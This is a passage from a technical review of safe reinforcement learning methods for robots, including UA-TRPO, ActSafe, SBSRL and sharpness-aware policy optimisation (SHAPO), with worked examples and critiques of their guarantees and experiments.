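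Over 50 training runs per task, UA-TRPO and TRPO had about the same average reward on three robots, and UA-TRPO's was significantly higher on the one-legged Hopper. In the worst fifth of runs, UA-TRPO did as well as TRPO or better throughout training, while TRPO's reward on Hopper fell over time. Queeney and colleagues also tested both algorithms with every component of the gradient shifted by one standard error in the harmful direction. UA-TRPO's reward was then 98% higher than TRPO's on the running robot HalfCheetah and 66% higher on the two-legged Walker2d.

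These results show that accounting for gradient error makes learning from small batches more reliable. They don't show fewer accidents, since the tasks had no cost limit and the "worst fifth" refers to whole training runs, not episodes. A designer could compute the gradient from the combined advantage of reward and cost, but batches without accidents would still be a problem. UA-TRPO is also pessimistic only about the direction of the next step, whereas Mani and colleagues perturb the policy itself towards worse performance.

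### A spread of policies learned from reward

An agent can also keep a distribution over the weights and train it like any other part of the network. Xu (2018), in *Variational Inference for Policy Gradient*, looks for the distribution p(θ) that maximises

E[R(θ)] + αH(p)

where R(θ) is now the expected return of the policy with weights θ, and H is the entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. The temperature α sets how much the spread counts. The solution, which Xu takes from an earlier method called Stein variational policy gradient, is

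p(θ) ∝ exp(R(θ)/α)

This has the form of a posterior, with the exponential of the return in place of a likelihood. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so Xu trains a simpler one to approximate it. In the simplest case, the program adds normal noise to each weight:

θᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and training adjusts both μᵢ and σᵢ. The mean μᵢ follows the ordinary policy gradient divided by α. The update for σᵢ has two parts:

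(1/α) · ξᵢ · ∂R/∂θᵢ + 1/σᵢ

If noise in a weight lowers the return, the first part reduces that weight's σᵢ. The second part always increases σᵢ, which prevents the distribution from collapsing to a single policy.

To see what the resulting spread measures, take the policy whose only parameter is the distance it keeps from the stairwell. Suppose the best distance is 0.5 metres and the return near it is

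R(θ) = R* − 50(θ − 0.5)²

so a policy that is off by 0.2 metres loses 2. With α = 1, the solution is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the calculation. The agent would keep the same spread after a million episodes, even if it then knew the best distance to the millimetre. If the designer lowers α to 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 metres without any new data. Xu suggests lowering α during training, in which case the spread narrows on a schedule.

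The spread is wide for weights that have little effect on the return. Such a weight may not matter at all, like one that only affects steering while the robot is parked at its charger, or the current policy may never reach the situation where it matters. If the robot has learned to avoid the stairwell, weights that affect only its steering there don't affect the return. Their gradient is zero, and the 1/σᵢ term keeps increasing their noise unless a prior limits it. If the robot later ends up at the stairwell, its steering will be especially erratic.

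This behaviour makes sense for exploration, because noise barely lowers the return where the return is flat, and trying different weights there may reveal something better. Xu proposes drawing new weights for different sessions, which lets the agent follow one consistent plan for a while, as Thompson sampling does. The behaviour is the opposite of what safety requires, because the agent acts more randomly where it has no evidence. The agent could still use the spread as a warning by comparing several sampled policies and slowing down when they disagree, but it would also slow down where the choice of action is known not to matter.

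In another version, networks compute a mean and a noise level from the state, and the action is the mean plus noise at that level plus a second random term. If both random terms are drawn anew at every step, their sum is normal noise with a larger variance. The agent then behaves exactly like one with an ordinary random policy, so one cannot distinguish uncertainty about the policy from randomness in the actions by observing its behaviour.

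Xu also derives versions for TRPO and proximal policy optimisation but reports no experiments. The case for this approach in safe learning is weak because there are no test results and no reason to expect the spread to vary with the amount of data.

### A posterior over the dynamics

Error bars on a gradient describe only the next small step, and a robot that never goes near the stairwell gets no gradient information about it. A posterior over the environment's dynamics can predict what untried policies would do. The next state is

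s′ = f(s, a) + noise

and the agent learns which functions f are compatible with its data. Every plausible f gives a cost for every policy, so the agent can reject a dangerous policy without running it.

Suppose the robot knows where the stairwell is but not how well its wheels grip the floor. The cost limit is 3, and its models predict these costs for two ways of passing:

| Grip | Passing at 0.5 m | Passing at 0.8 m |
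|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Poor | 6 | 2 |

The average predicted cost at 0.5 metres is 2.3, so an agent that plans with the average would pass at that distance. An agent that requires every model's prediction to be within the limit must stay 0.8 metres away. The robot can measure its grip while passing at 0.8 metres or while braking in an open hall. If the data rule out poor grip, the highest prediction at 0.5 metres drops to 1 and the closer path becomes acceptable. Unlike a cautious critic, which needs evidence from the stairwell itself, a dynamics model can use some evidence from elsewhere.

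ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process to predict the mean and standard deviation of the next state. A dynamics function f is plausible if it stays within a set multiple of the standard deviation from the mean everywhere, and a policy is safe if its cost under the worst plausible f is at most d. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the reward and runs the safe policy predicted to visit the most uncertain states and actions. After that, it maximises reward using only safe policies.

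The exploration phase is needed because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. An agent that only pursues reward may settle on a policy deep inside that set and never collect the data needed to enlarge it. In the example, it might keep passing at 0.8 metres and never learn whether 0.5 metres is safe.

With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and after enough exploration the agent finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by safe steps. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length. For episodes of 100 steps, that factor alone is a trillion, so the theorem shows that exploration eventually ends but doesn't give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

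The guarantees also require a policy that is safe from the start, known reward and cost functions, a limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, and normally distributed noise. SafeOpt depends on a similar limit on irregularity, which engineers usually can't derive. Unlike with SafeOpt, the policy can have any number of parameters, because the agent learns about the dynamics instead of comparing weight settings.

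In practice, the program can't search all plausible functions for the worst one, so As and colleagues approximate the search with an existing method that uses the model's uncertainty. For camera images, they replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Neither the approximate search nor the ensemble has the full guarantee.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a pendulum task and a cart-pole task for ten episodes each without any safety cost. A version that planned with the mean prediction broke the constraints, so pessimism was what kept ActSafe within them, though it also lowered the final reward. With camera images, ActSafe had far fewer violations than earlier safe methods on navigation tasks from Safety Gym, and slightly less reward than one of them. But every agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. These steps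 were less than 5% of the data, but they came when the networks had been trained least. The comparison therefore shows safer learning only after a rough model is available, and on a real robot that model would have to come from a simulator or supervised practice.

### Checking a policy against sampled dynamics

The gap between ActSafe's theorem and its program led Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, to replace the search for the worst function with a finite sample. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. As data arrive, it clips each function to the range that the data still allow. A policy is acceptable if its cost under every one of the M functions is at most

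d − Δ

where Δ is a safety margin. The proof needs at least one sampled function to lie within a small distance ζ of the true one everywhere. The margin then covers the remaining difference. If p is the chance that a single draw is that close, the required number of samples for a failure probability δ is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

and p = exp(−k(B²/2 + φ)), where k is the number of state variables, B is a bound on how far the true dynamics depart from the prior model, and φ grows as ζ shrinks. With k = 3, B = 1 and φ = 3, p is about 0.003%, and M has to be about 109,000 for δ = 5%.

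The margin is demanding too. Its formula is

Δ = ζ √k T² C / σ

where T is the episode length, C is the highest possible cost per step and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics. With T = 100, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and k = 3, a margin of 1 requires one sample to match the true dynamics to within 0.000006 everywhere. A larger ζ needs fewer samples but a wider margin, and a wide enough margin leaves no acceptable policy.

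Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and use 30 samples in their experiments. Their planner also heavily penalizes breaking the limit instead of strictly enforcing it. SBSRL's proof covers a method that a computer could in principle run, which is an advance on ActSafe, but it does not cover the version they tested.

SBSRL also replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase with a constraint. In every episode the agent maximises reward, but its policy must visit states and actions whose total uncertainty is above a threshold. If the most rewarding policy is informative enough, the constraint changes nothing. When no acceptable policy reaches the threshold, the agent has little left to learn about the policies it may use, and exploration ends. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is then nearly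 optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are both safe but every path in between hits it, an agent that starts on the left may never find a better path on the right.

On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training in all five runs and came close to the best possible reward. Applying the limit only to the mean prediction led to violations on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

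The most relevant test for safe exploration used a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The car made 60 decisions per second, with delays in its sensors and motors. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the agent first trained on recordings of real drives. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three runs, SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit while learning. Applying the limit to the average of the critics instead of the whole ensemble led to higher costs. Uncertainty about the dynamics thus affected the actor through predicted costs, much as in the critic-side methods, and the actor still had a single setting of its weights.

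There were only three runs, and the recordings supplied the prior knowledge that a randomly initialised actor lacks. ActSafe and SBSRL also limit only the expected cost of an episode, not the tail of its cost distribution. Vignola and colleagues note that their method also assumes separate episodes, so someone has to return the robot to its starting position after each one.

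## A policy update that is pessimistic about its own parameters

UA-TRPO accounts for possible error in the gradient behind the next step, whereas sharpness-aware policy optimization (SHAPO), from Mani and colleagues, accounts for uncertainty in the current policy. Before each update, SHAPO finds a policy that behaves almost like the current one but should perform worse, and computes the update direction there. The technique comes from image classification, where it was used to improve accuracy on new images rather than safety.

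### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Training a classifier means finding weights w with a low loss L(w), the average error on the training examples. A large network has many such settings, and some do much better on new examples than others. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Their method, SAM, minimises over w the quantity

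max L(w + ε), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ‖ε‖ is the length of the change to the weights and ρ is its limit.

Suppose one parameter setting has a loss of 1.0, which rises to 3.0 at its worst neighbour, and another has a loss of 1.1, which rises only to 1.2. The first setting is better under ordinary training, but SAM ranks settings by their worst nearby loss, which makes the second better. The rise, 2.0 for the first setting and 0.1 for the second, is called the sharpness. Foret and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the loss on new examples is very probably no higher than the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights.

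Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as linear within it. The worst neighbour then lies a distance ρ along the gradient. SAM moves the weights there, computes a second gradient, then moves the weights back and updates them with that second gradient. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data and compared SAM with the better of the two ordinary results. SAM still reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 2.2% to 1.6%.

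### Flat rewards and robust policies

Researchers first applied SAM to reinforcement learning to reduce overfitting to early experience. In *PLASTIC*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) used it on both the actor and the critic of soft actor-critic. On simulated control tasks, it raised the average score of the middle half of runs from 213 to 278, although the error ranges overlapped. In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walking robots with a variant that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. The resulting policies performed better under noisy actions and changes in the simulator's physics.

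Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then tried to explain why flatness should make a policy robust. They also combined SAM with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trained it in undisturbed simulations. In a simple navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the SAM version kept a wider margin. The table shows the average reward of three simulated robots before and after Lee and Yoon added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every action:

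| Robot | PPO | PPO with noise | SAM and PPO | SAM and PPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

On Walker2d, the SAM version kept 40% of its reward under noise, while ordinary PPO kept 12%. The SAM version also performed better when the robot's torso was 20% heavier. Lee and Yoon report similar results for TRPO, on which SHAPO builds, but their TRPO rewards for changed mass and friction are identical to the PPO rewards, so only the TRPO results with action noise can count as separate evidence.

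Their theoretical argument concerns policies that add normal noise of a fixed size to an average action. A small change ε in the weights shifts the average action by about Jε, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the action with respect to the weights. If no weight change shorter than E lowers the return, then none of the resulting action shifts lowers it either. Lee and Yoon conclude that the policy tolerates action shifts up to a size Δ, where

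Δ ≤ ‖J‖ E

and ‖J‖ is the largest action shift per unit of weight change.

This is an upper limit on the tolerance, so it does not guarantee any tolerance. Suppose one weight changes the steering by 2 per unit and another changes the speed by 0.1 per unit. With E = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 2, but flatness protects the policy only against speed changes of up to 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result and also assumes that the weights can produce a shift in any direction. Even then, the guaranteed tolerance depends on the weakest effect, 0.1 here, rather than the strongest. That paper applies flatness to language models that exploit flaws in their reward signal, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM to train language models on problems with checkable answers.

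Lee and Yoon disturbed policies that had finished training. Their experiments had no cost limit and did not count accidents during learning, which Mani and colleagues set out to reduce.

### The SHAPO update

SHAPO changes only the gradient that an on-policy algorithm uses for its actor. Added to TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate objective L at the current weights θ₀.
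2. Step to the nearby policy that should perform worst: ε_Down = −√(2δ_Down / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g.
3. Compute the gradient of L again at θ₀ + ε_Down, using the same batch of data. Call it g̃.
4. Go back to θ₀ and take an ordinary TRPO step with g̃ in place of g.

F is the Fisher matrix at θ₀, and δ_Down and δ_Up limit the KL divergence of the two steps. The formula in step 2 is the TRPO step with its sign reversed.

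Suppose two weights affect behaviour equally, so that F is the identity matrix, and the surrogate predicts that changes ε₁ and ε₂ will improve performance by

ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₂²

At θ₀ the gradient is (1, 1). With δ_Down = 0.005, step 2 has length 0.1 and lowers each weight by 0.071. The gradient at this new point is (1, 1.28), because lowering the second weight further would now do more harm than lowering the first. With δ_Up = 0.01, TRPO would use the gradient at θ₀ and raise both weights by 0.1. SHAPO instead raises the first by 0.087 and the second by 0.112, giving more priority to the weight whose errors do more harm.

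SHAPO's update differs from TRPO's only because the surrogate is curved. If the surrogate were linear, both gradients would be equal and the two methods would make the same update. In the TRPO version of SHAPO, curvature changes only the direction of the update. Step 4 always uses the full allowance δ_Up, so an uncertain policy doesn't get a smaller update than a well-tested one.

The robot never drives with the perturbed policy. The program evaluates it on recorded data with the surrogate, which is accurate only if the perturbed policy stays close to the one that collected the data. Mani and colleagues therefore limit the KL divergence instead of the distance in the weights.

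Step 2 finds a dangerous policy only if the advantages already reflect the danger. As with UA-TRPO, a batch without falls does not reveal the danger. If its advantages favour passing closer to the stairwell to save time, the nearby policy with the worst predicted performance is one that stays farther from the edge and arrives later, so the perturbation protects against arriving late rather than against falling.

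Even when the advantages are accurate, "worst" means worst for reward and cost combined. In the earlier shortcut example, SHAPO would treat the shortcut as a bad action with λ = 30 and as a good one with λ = 10. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps reward and cost separate, so it needs two SHAPO gradients, one for each.

### The worst neighbour as a lower quantile

The size of step 2 could be just another setting to tune, but Mani and colleagues give it a statistical meaning. They assume, rather than derive from a likelihood, that uncertainty about the weights follows the normal distribution

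N(θ₀, F⁻¹/n)

where n is the number of independent samples behind the current weights. The distribution narrows as n grows. It is also wide in directions that hardly affect behaviour on the visited states, where F is small.

For a small change ε in the weights, the predicted change in performance is gᵀε. If the weights are uncertain, this prediction is uncertain too. It has a mean of zero and the variance

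σ² = gᵀF⁻¹g / n

Let z be the point that a fraction α of a standard normal distribution lies below, such as −1.645 for α = 5%. A policy drawn from the assumed distribution then has a 5% chance of a predicted change below −1.645σ. Many different weight settings lie at or below this level. The theorem in *SHAPO* states that the most probable of them is exactly the policy that step 2 reaches, provided that

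δ_Down = z² / (2n)

The idea of the proof is that two searches lead to the same place. Under the assumed distribution, the logarithm of the probability density at θ₀ + ε is a constant minus

n · ½ εᵀFε

and ½ εᵀFε is the approximate KL divergence from the current policy. Among policies with a given predicted loss, the most probable is therefore the one with the smallest KL divergence. Step 2 fixes the KL divergence instead and looks for the largest loss. Both searches lead along −F⁻¹g, so only the distances remain to be compared. At the end of step 2 the predicted loss is √(2δ_Down) · √(gᵀF⁻¹g), and at the quantile it is |z| · √(gᵀF⁻¹g) / √n. Setting them equal gives the formula.

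With gᵀF⁻¹g = 4 and n = 400, for example, σ is 0.1. For the 5% quantile, δ_Down is about 0.0034, and the perturbed policy should perform 0.16 worse than the current one. Its predicted performance is

estimated performance of the current policy − |z| · σ

This has the same form as a critic's pessimistic reward estimate, which is the mean minus k standard deviations, except that |z| replaces k. But SHAPO's σ describes the whole policy instead of one action, and the program never subtracts σ from a value. The program uses the point where performance would be that low only to compute the next gradient, so the pessimism can't affect behaviour before the next update.

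The quantile is hard to interpret without knowing n, so Mani and colleagues treated δ_Down as a constant to tune. Their most common value was 0.0001. With n = 20,000, this would put the perturbed policy at the 2.3% quantile, but with n = 20 it would be at the 47% quantile, which is hardly pessimistic.

### What happens to a rare action

A simple example with one state shows how the second gradient can favour caution. The policy draws its action a from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its only parameter is the mean, which is currently 0. An action with advantage A contributes A · a to the ordinary gradient. This moves the mean towards actions with positive advantage and away from those with negative advantage, in proportion to the action's distance from the mean.

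SHAPO first shifts the mean by ρ in the harmful direction. For this policy the KL divergence is half the squared shift, so ρ = √(2δ_Down). If the action is bad, the harmful direction is towards it, and the distance between action and mean shrinks from ‖a‖ to ‖a‖ − ρ. If the action is good, the distance grows to ‖a‖ + ρ. Writing D for the new distance, the size of the new gradient is

|A| · D · exp( (‖a‖² − D²) / 2 )

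The exponential is the ratio of the action's probabilities under the perturbed and current policies. Shifting the mean towards a rare action makes that action much more likely, so it gets more weight.

For an action of size 3 and ρ = 0.1, the ordinary gradient has size 3 per unit of advantage. If the action is unsafe, D is 2.9 and SHAPO's gradient is 2.9 · e^0.295, or about 3.9. If it is safe, D is 3.1 and the gradient is 3.1 · e^−0.305, or about 2.3. The same formula gives these sizes for other actions:

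| Size of action | Ordinary gradient | SHAPO, unsafe action | SHAPO, safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.79 | 2.73 |

With a single action dimension, the policy draws an action three or more standard deviations from the mean only about once in 370 tries. When an action this rare leads to an accident, it changes the policy more than it would in TRPO, and when it leads to a success, it changes the policy less. The effect is reversed for common actions, those within one standard deviation of the mean.

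The effect is smaller at the settings used in practice than in this example. A ρ of 0.1 corresponds to δ_Down = 0.005, but Mani and colleagues searched only values between 0.00001 and 0.001. At their most common value, 0.0001, ρ is 0.014, and the gradient for the unsafe action of size 3 is 3.11 instead of 3.90. In a network, the KL limit applies to the average over visited states, so the policy may still shift much further in a rarely visited state.

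The example also gives each action its own perturbation, while the real algorithm computes one for the whole batch and moves the policy against the total gradient. In the one-parameter model, an unsafe action of size 3 gets the larger weight of 3.9 only if the total gradient points away from it. If the other actions in the batch pull the total gradient towards it, its weight is 2.3, less than in TRPO. Suppose steering closer to the stairwell saves time in most episodes and causes a fall in one. SHAPO increases the influence of the fall if the fall outweighs the saved time, and decreases it if the saved time outweighs the fall. SHAPO therefore does not always weigh accidents more heavily, and the case for it depends on experiments.

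### Cost and reward during training

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four on-policy algorithms that handle costs in different ways:

- CPO enforces the cost limit within each trust-region update.
- PIDLag is TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
- CRPO improves the reward while the expected cost is within the limit, and otherwise reduces the cost.
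- SauteRL adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can act more carefully as the budget runs out.

Mani and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In PointGoal1 a robot drives to a series of goals around hazardous areas, and in PointButton1 it has to press the right buttons and avoid hazards. Both had a cost limit of 10 and ran for 10 million steps. In the other two tasks, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d had to run fast without falling for 5 million steps. Their cost limit was zero, so they left out SauteRL, which would have had no budget to track.

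They trained every version five times and compared the reward with the cost rate, or with the total number of falls for the running robots. Both safety measures include accidents during training. They report that SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. On PointGoal1, SauteRL already had the lowest cost rate, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the reward.

The paper shows its results for cost, falls and reward only in plots and gives numbers only for running time, so one can't state by what percentage SHAPO reduced accidents or compare the reduction precisely with that of a critic-side method. The plots show standard errors, but five runs are few for an algorithm whose results can vary widely between random seeds.

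A safer result could also come from giving up reward. To check for this, Mani and colleagues varied the initial Lagrange multiplier of PIDLag, which shifts the balance between reward and cost. SHAPO gave a better combination of the two at every setting they tried. This is better evidence than a single comparison because it shows that adjusting the baseline in at least this way did not produce the same improvement.

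The comparison still favours SHAPO in two ways. Mani and colleagues used baseline settings already optimised in public implementations, then searched for the best values of SHAPO's two additional settings. The full method also applies ordinary SAM to the critic, so the main results combine two changes, although in a separate test most of the safety gain came from the change to the actor.

When δ_Down is very small, the algorithm behaves like its baseline, and when it is large, training becomes unstable because the surrogate no longer describes the perturbed policy. A range of values in between worked well. Mani and colleagues also tried replacing the KL limit with a Euclidean one, as in the original SAM. The KL version did better across the tasks and algorithms they compared, which supports measuring the perturbation by its effect on behaviour. These results, too, appear only as plots.

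### Tails and tasks without accidents

Averages can hide rare high-cost episodes, so Mani and colleagues also plotted the distribution of costs per episode. On Ant, SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile, which the baselines did not do consistently. On Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near one, and Mani and colleagues reported an improvement at the 80th percentile instead.

A fall ends the episode on both robots, so an episode's cost is either 0 or 1. The 80th percentile is therefore zero when fewer than 20% of episodes end in a fall and one when more than 20% do. A drop in this percentile means falls have become less frequent, which the total number of falls already shows. Similarly, a 95th percentile near one means at least about one Walker2d episode in 20 still ended in a fall. Tail statistics would be more informative in tasks where cost can vary widely between episodes, as in Tetteh and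 Fleming's navigation experiments.

SHAPO can also work without a separate cost signal. Mani and colleagues added it to PPO on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With PPO, step 4 is an ordinary gradient step, so SHAPO can change the length of the update as well as its direction. PPO learned faster with SHAPO on Ant and Walker2d, and fewer episodes ended early. SHAPO brought little improvement on HalfCheetah. Mani and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of falls in HalfCheetah, where an episode continues however badly the robot moves, so a pessimistic update has no group of very bad outcomes to prevent.

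That explanation fits their three robots but not Lee and Yoon's results. In undisturbed simulations, SAM with PPO scored 37% higher than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah but only 5% higher on Walker2d. The two studies used different perturbations and settings, so the contrast does not refute the explanation, but it does suggest that a sharpness-aware update can improve learning for reasons unrelated to accidents. Better learning alone could account for some of the reduction in falls on Ant and Walker2d.

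### Running time

Each SHAPO update requires an additional gradient and an additional solution of the trust-region problem, but no ensemble or stored posterior. On PointGoal1, training PIDLag for 10 million steps took 85 minutes, and adding SHAPO increased this by 18% to 100 minutes. The time per update rose from 4 to 5.5 seconds. These times are averages over five runs on a ten-core processor without a graphics card, with five simulations in parallel.

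The total time rose by a smaller percentage than the update time because the program spends most of its time collecting data. On a real robot, the additional computation would matter even less, because 10 million steps at ten decisions per second would take more than 11 days.

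## Does sharpness measure epistemic uncertainty?

SHAPO takes little compute because it never builds a posterior over the weights θ. Mani and colleagues instead use sharpness, the sensitivity of the surrogate to tiny changes in θ, as a proxy for the actor's epistemic uncertainty. They reason that the policy has too little data behind it where such changes can alter the outcome. If this is right, perturbing the weights can substitute for the posterior. Otherwise, SHAPO may still make training safer, but there is no reason to expect it to be most cautious where data are scarce.

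### The statistical argument

The normal distribution N(θ₀, F⁻¹/n) comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a result about Bayesian inference. Suppose we fit a model with a fixed number of unknown parameters to n independent observations, the model is correct for some setting of those parameters, and the likelihood is smooth. As n grows, the prior stops mattering and the posterior approaches a normal distribution with covariance F⁻¹/n, where F is the Fisher matrix for one observation.

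The wet-floor example meets these conditions. Each crossing ends in a slip with probability p, and the Fisher information per crossing is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 51 when p is 2%. After 10,000 crossings the posterior variance is 1/(51 × 10,000), so the posterior standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, the same as the standard error found earlier.

Sharpness-aware training (SAM) is also linked to Bayesian objectives. A common Bayesian objective puts a normal distribution around the weights, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and minimises the average loss over it. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ. At the bottom of a valley with one weight and curvature h, the average loss is ½hσ² above the minimum and the highest loss is ½hρ² above it, so both objectives favour flat valleys. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, prove a general version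 of this link. They replace the average loss with its tightest bound of a certain convex form, which gives a formula containing the highest loss. For every ρ there is a σ for which this relaxed Bayesian objective has the same solutions as SAM, provided that SAM's perturbation has its full length at those solutions.

In this correspondence SAM finds the centre of the distribution, and the designer fixes its width in advance. Möllenhoff and Khan found plain SAM overconfident on a small problem whose exact posterior they could compute. To obtain uncertainty estimates, they extended the algorithm so that it learns a variance for each weight:

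1/(N · s)

The formula for a weight's variance uses N, the number of training examples, and s, a running estimate of how sharply the loss depends on that weight. On CIFAR-10, without artificially varied images, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.6% with the extension of SAM. With plain SAM it was 7.1% or 2.3%, depending on the underlying optimiser. SHAPO has no reliable value for N, so sharpness alone does not give it the variance.

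### Policies on the edge of failure

Experiments on simulated robots support the claim that tiny changes in θ can be dangerous. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues took 600 policies from the training of a four-legged robot and applied 1,000 alternative single updates to each. The policy, simulator and starting position involved no randomness, so every difference in return came from the update. For some policies, up to about one update in ten cut the return to less than half its usual value. Others with the same average return were much more stable. On two other robots, the failing policies typically earned reward as fast as the successful ones until a sudden misstep.

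Rahn and colleagues also tried to steer training away from such policies. Before accepting an update, their algorithm tried many further updates from the new weights, ran the resulting policies and rejected the original update if the CVaR of those policies' returns had dropped too far. Within 40 updates, this reduced the chance of a collapse more than ordinary training did. On a real robot, running these policies would cause some of the falls that the check is meant to prevent. SHAPO avoids this by evaluating its perturbed policy only on recorded data.

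The critic does not reliably predict these collapses. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) generated 10,000 updates for each of four simulated robots and compared the critic's values with the actual returns. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah but 0.20 on Walker2D. This fits Mani and colleagues' view that critic-side methods miss something about the actor. But Jabs and colleagues also used a distributional critic to reduce the problem on Walker2D and Hopper, by penalising states where it predicted returns with heavy tails. The standard deviation of returns after an update fell from 799 to 196 on Walker2D and from 234 to 58 on Hopper, although it rose from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah.

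None of these results shows that the sensitivity comes from a lack of data. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, ruled out that explanation as far as they could. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller for simulated walking robots. The robots and the expert were deterministic, and the networks were large enough to represent the expert's policy. In one version, every training step used fresh expert episodes. The networks copied single actions more and more accurately, but their rewards swung widely from one update to the next. Block and colleagues found that the policies around a good one were an irregular mixture of good and bad.

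Larger batches, lower learning rates and averaging the weights over recent updates all reduced the swings. Block and colleagues conclude that noise in the updates causes the swings, and that this noise is amplified as the robot reacts to the results of its own earlier actions. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. More data about the robot would not change that growth rate, so the sensitivity in this experiment is not epistemic uncertainty. An agent that learns from reward may have both this sensitivity and epistemic uncertainty, and measuring sharpness does not separate them.

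Sharpness can also be low where uncertainty is high. Suppose some weights affect the robot's steering only at the stairwell, and the latest batch contains no visit there. Changing those weights has no effect on the surrogate, so the surrogate is flat in those directions and SHAPO leaves the weights unchanged, even though they are the ones the agent has the least evidence about.

### The theorem applied to a policy

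A policy does not meet the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Its weights come from gradient steps on an objective that changes with every batch, and no likelihood connects them to reward or cost. SHAPO's Fisher matrix is computed from a likelihood, π(a|s; θ), but this is the probability of the robot's own actions. Taken literally, N(θ₀, F⁻¹/n) describes what an outside observer could infer about the policy's weights from n independent actions, even though those weights are already stored in the training program.

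For example, suppose the policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 actions, an observer can estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.1. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the standard error is 0.01. By this measure, the narrower policy is ten times as certain, even if its distribution narrowed after a few lucky episodes.

Mani and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their choice of distribution, which they call a practical starting point. Even with a reliable value for n, the likelihood would still be missing.

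Even if we accept the distribution, SHAPO would not be especially careful in rarely visited places. Suppose two weights are alike except that one affects steering only in the corridor, which makes up 99% of the visited states, and the other only at the stairwell, which makes up 1%. The Fisher information about the stairwell weight is 99 times smaller, so the assumed posterior is about ten times as wide for that weight. But the gradient for the stairwell weight is also 99 times smaller, because the stairwell contributes so little to average performance. SHAPO shifts the weights in proportion to F⁻¹g, the inverse Fisher information times the gradient, so the two differences cancel and both weights shift equally.

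### Curvature and the quantile

The quantile result treats the surrogate as linear. With an exactly linear surrogate, SHAPO would make the same update as TRPO, so the result cannot by itself explain why SHAPO behaves differently. Adding curvature repairs part of the argument. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the surrogate, SHAPO's gradient for a small perturbation is approximately

g̃ ≈ g − √(2δ_Down) · HF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)

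With F held constant, this is the gradient of

predicted performance − √(2δ_Down) · √(gᵀF⁻¹g)

The subtracted penalty is the |z|σ of the quantile result, and it changes with θ because g does. In the earlier example with two weights, the penalty is 0.1 times the length of the gradient. Raising the second weight by 0.01 shortens the gradient from 1.414 to 1.386, which reduces the penalty by 0.0028. That is a reduction of 0.28 per unit of weight, the same amount that SHAPO added to the second weight's gradient.

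For small perturbations, SHAPO therefore improves a pessimistic estimate. But F and n are the same for every candidate policy, so the estimate doesn't favour policies supported by more data. A cautious critic steers the agent towards well-known actions because its error bars are narrower there, whereas SHAPO favours policies whose predicted performance changes little when the weights change, even if those policies are less well known.

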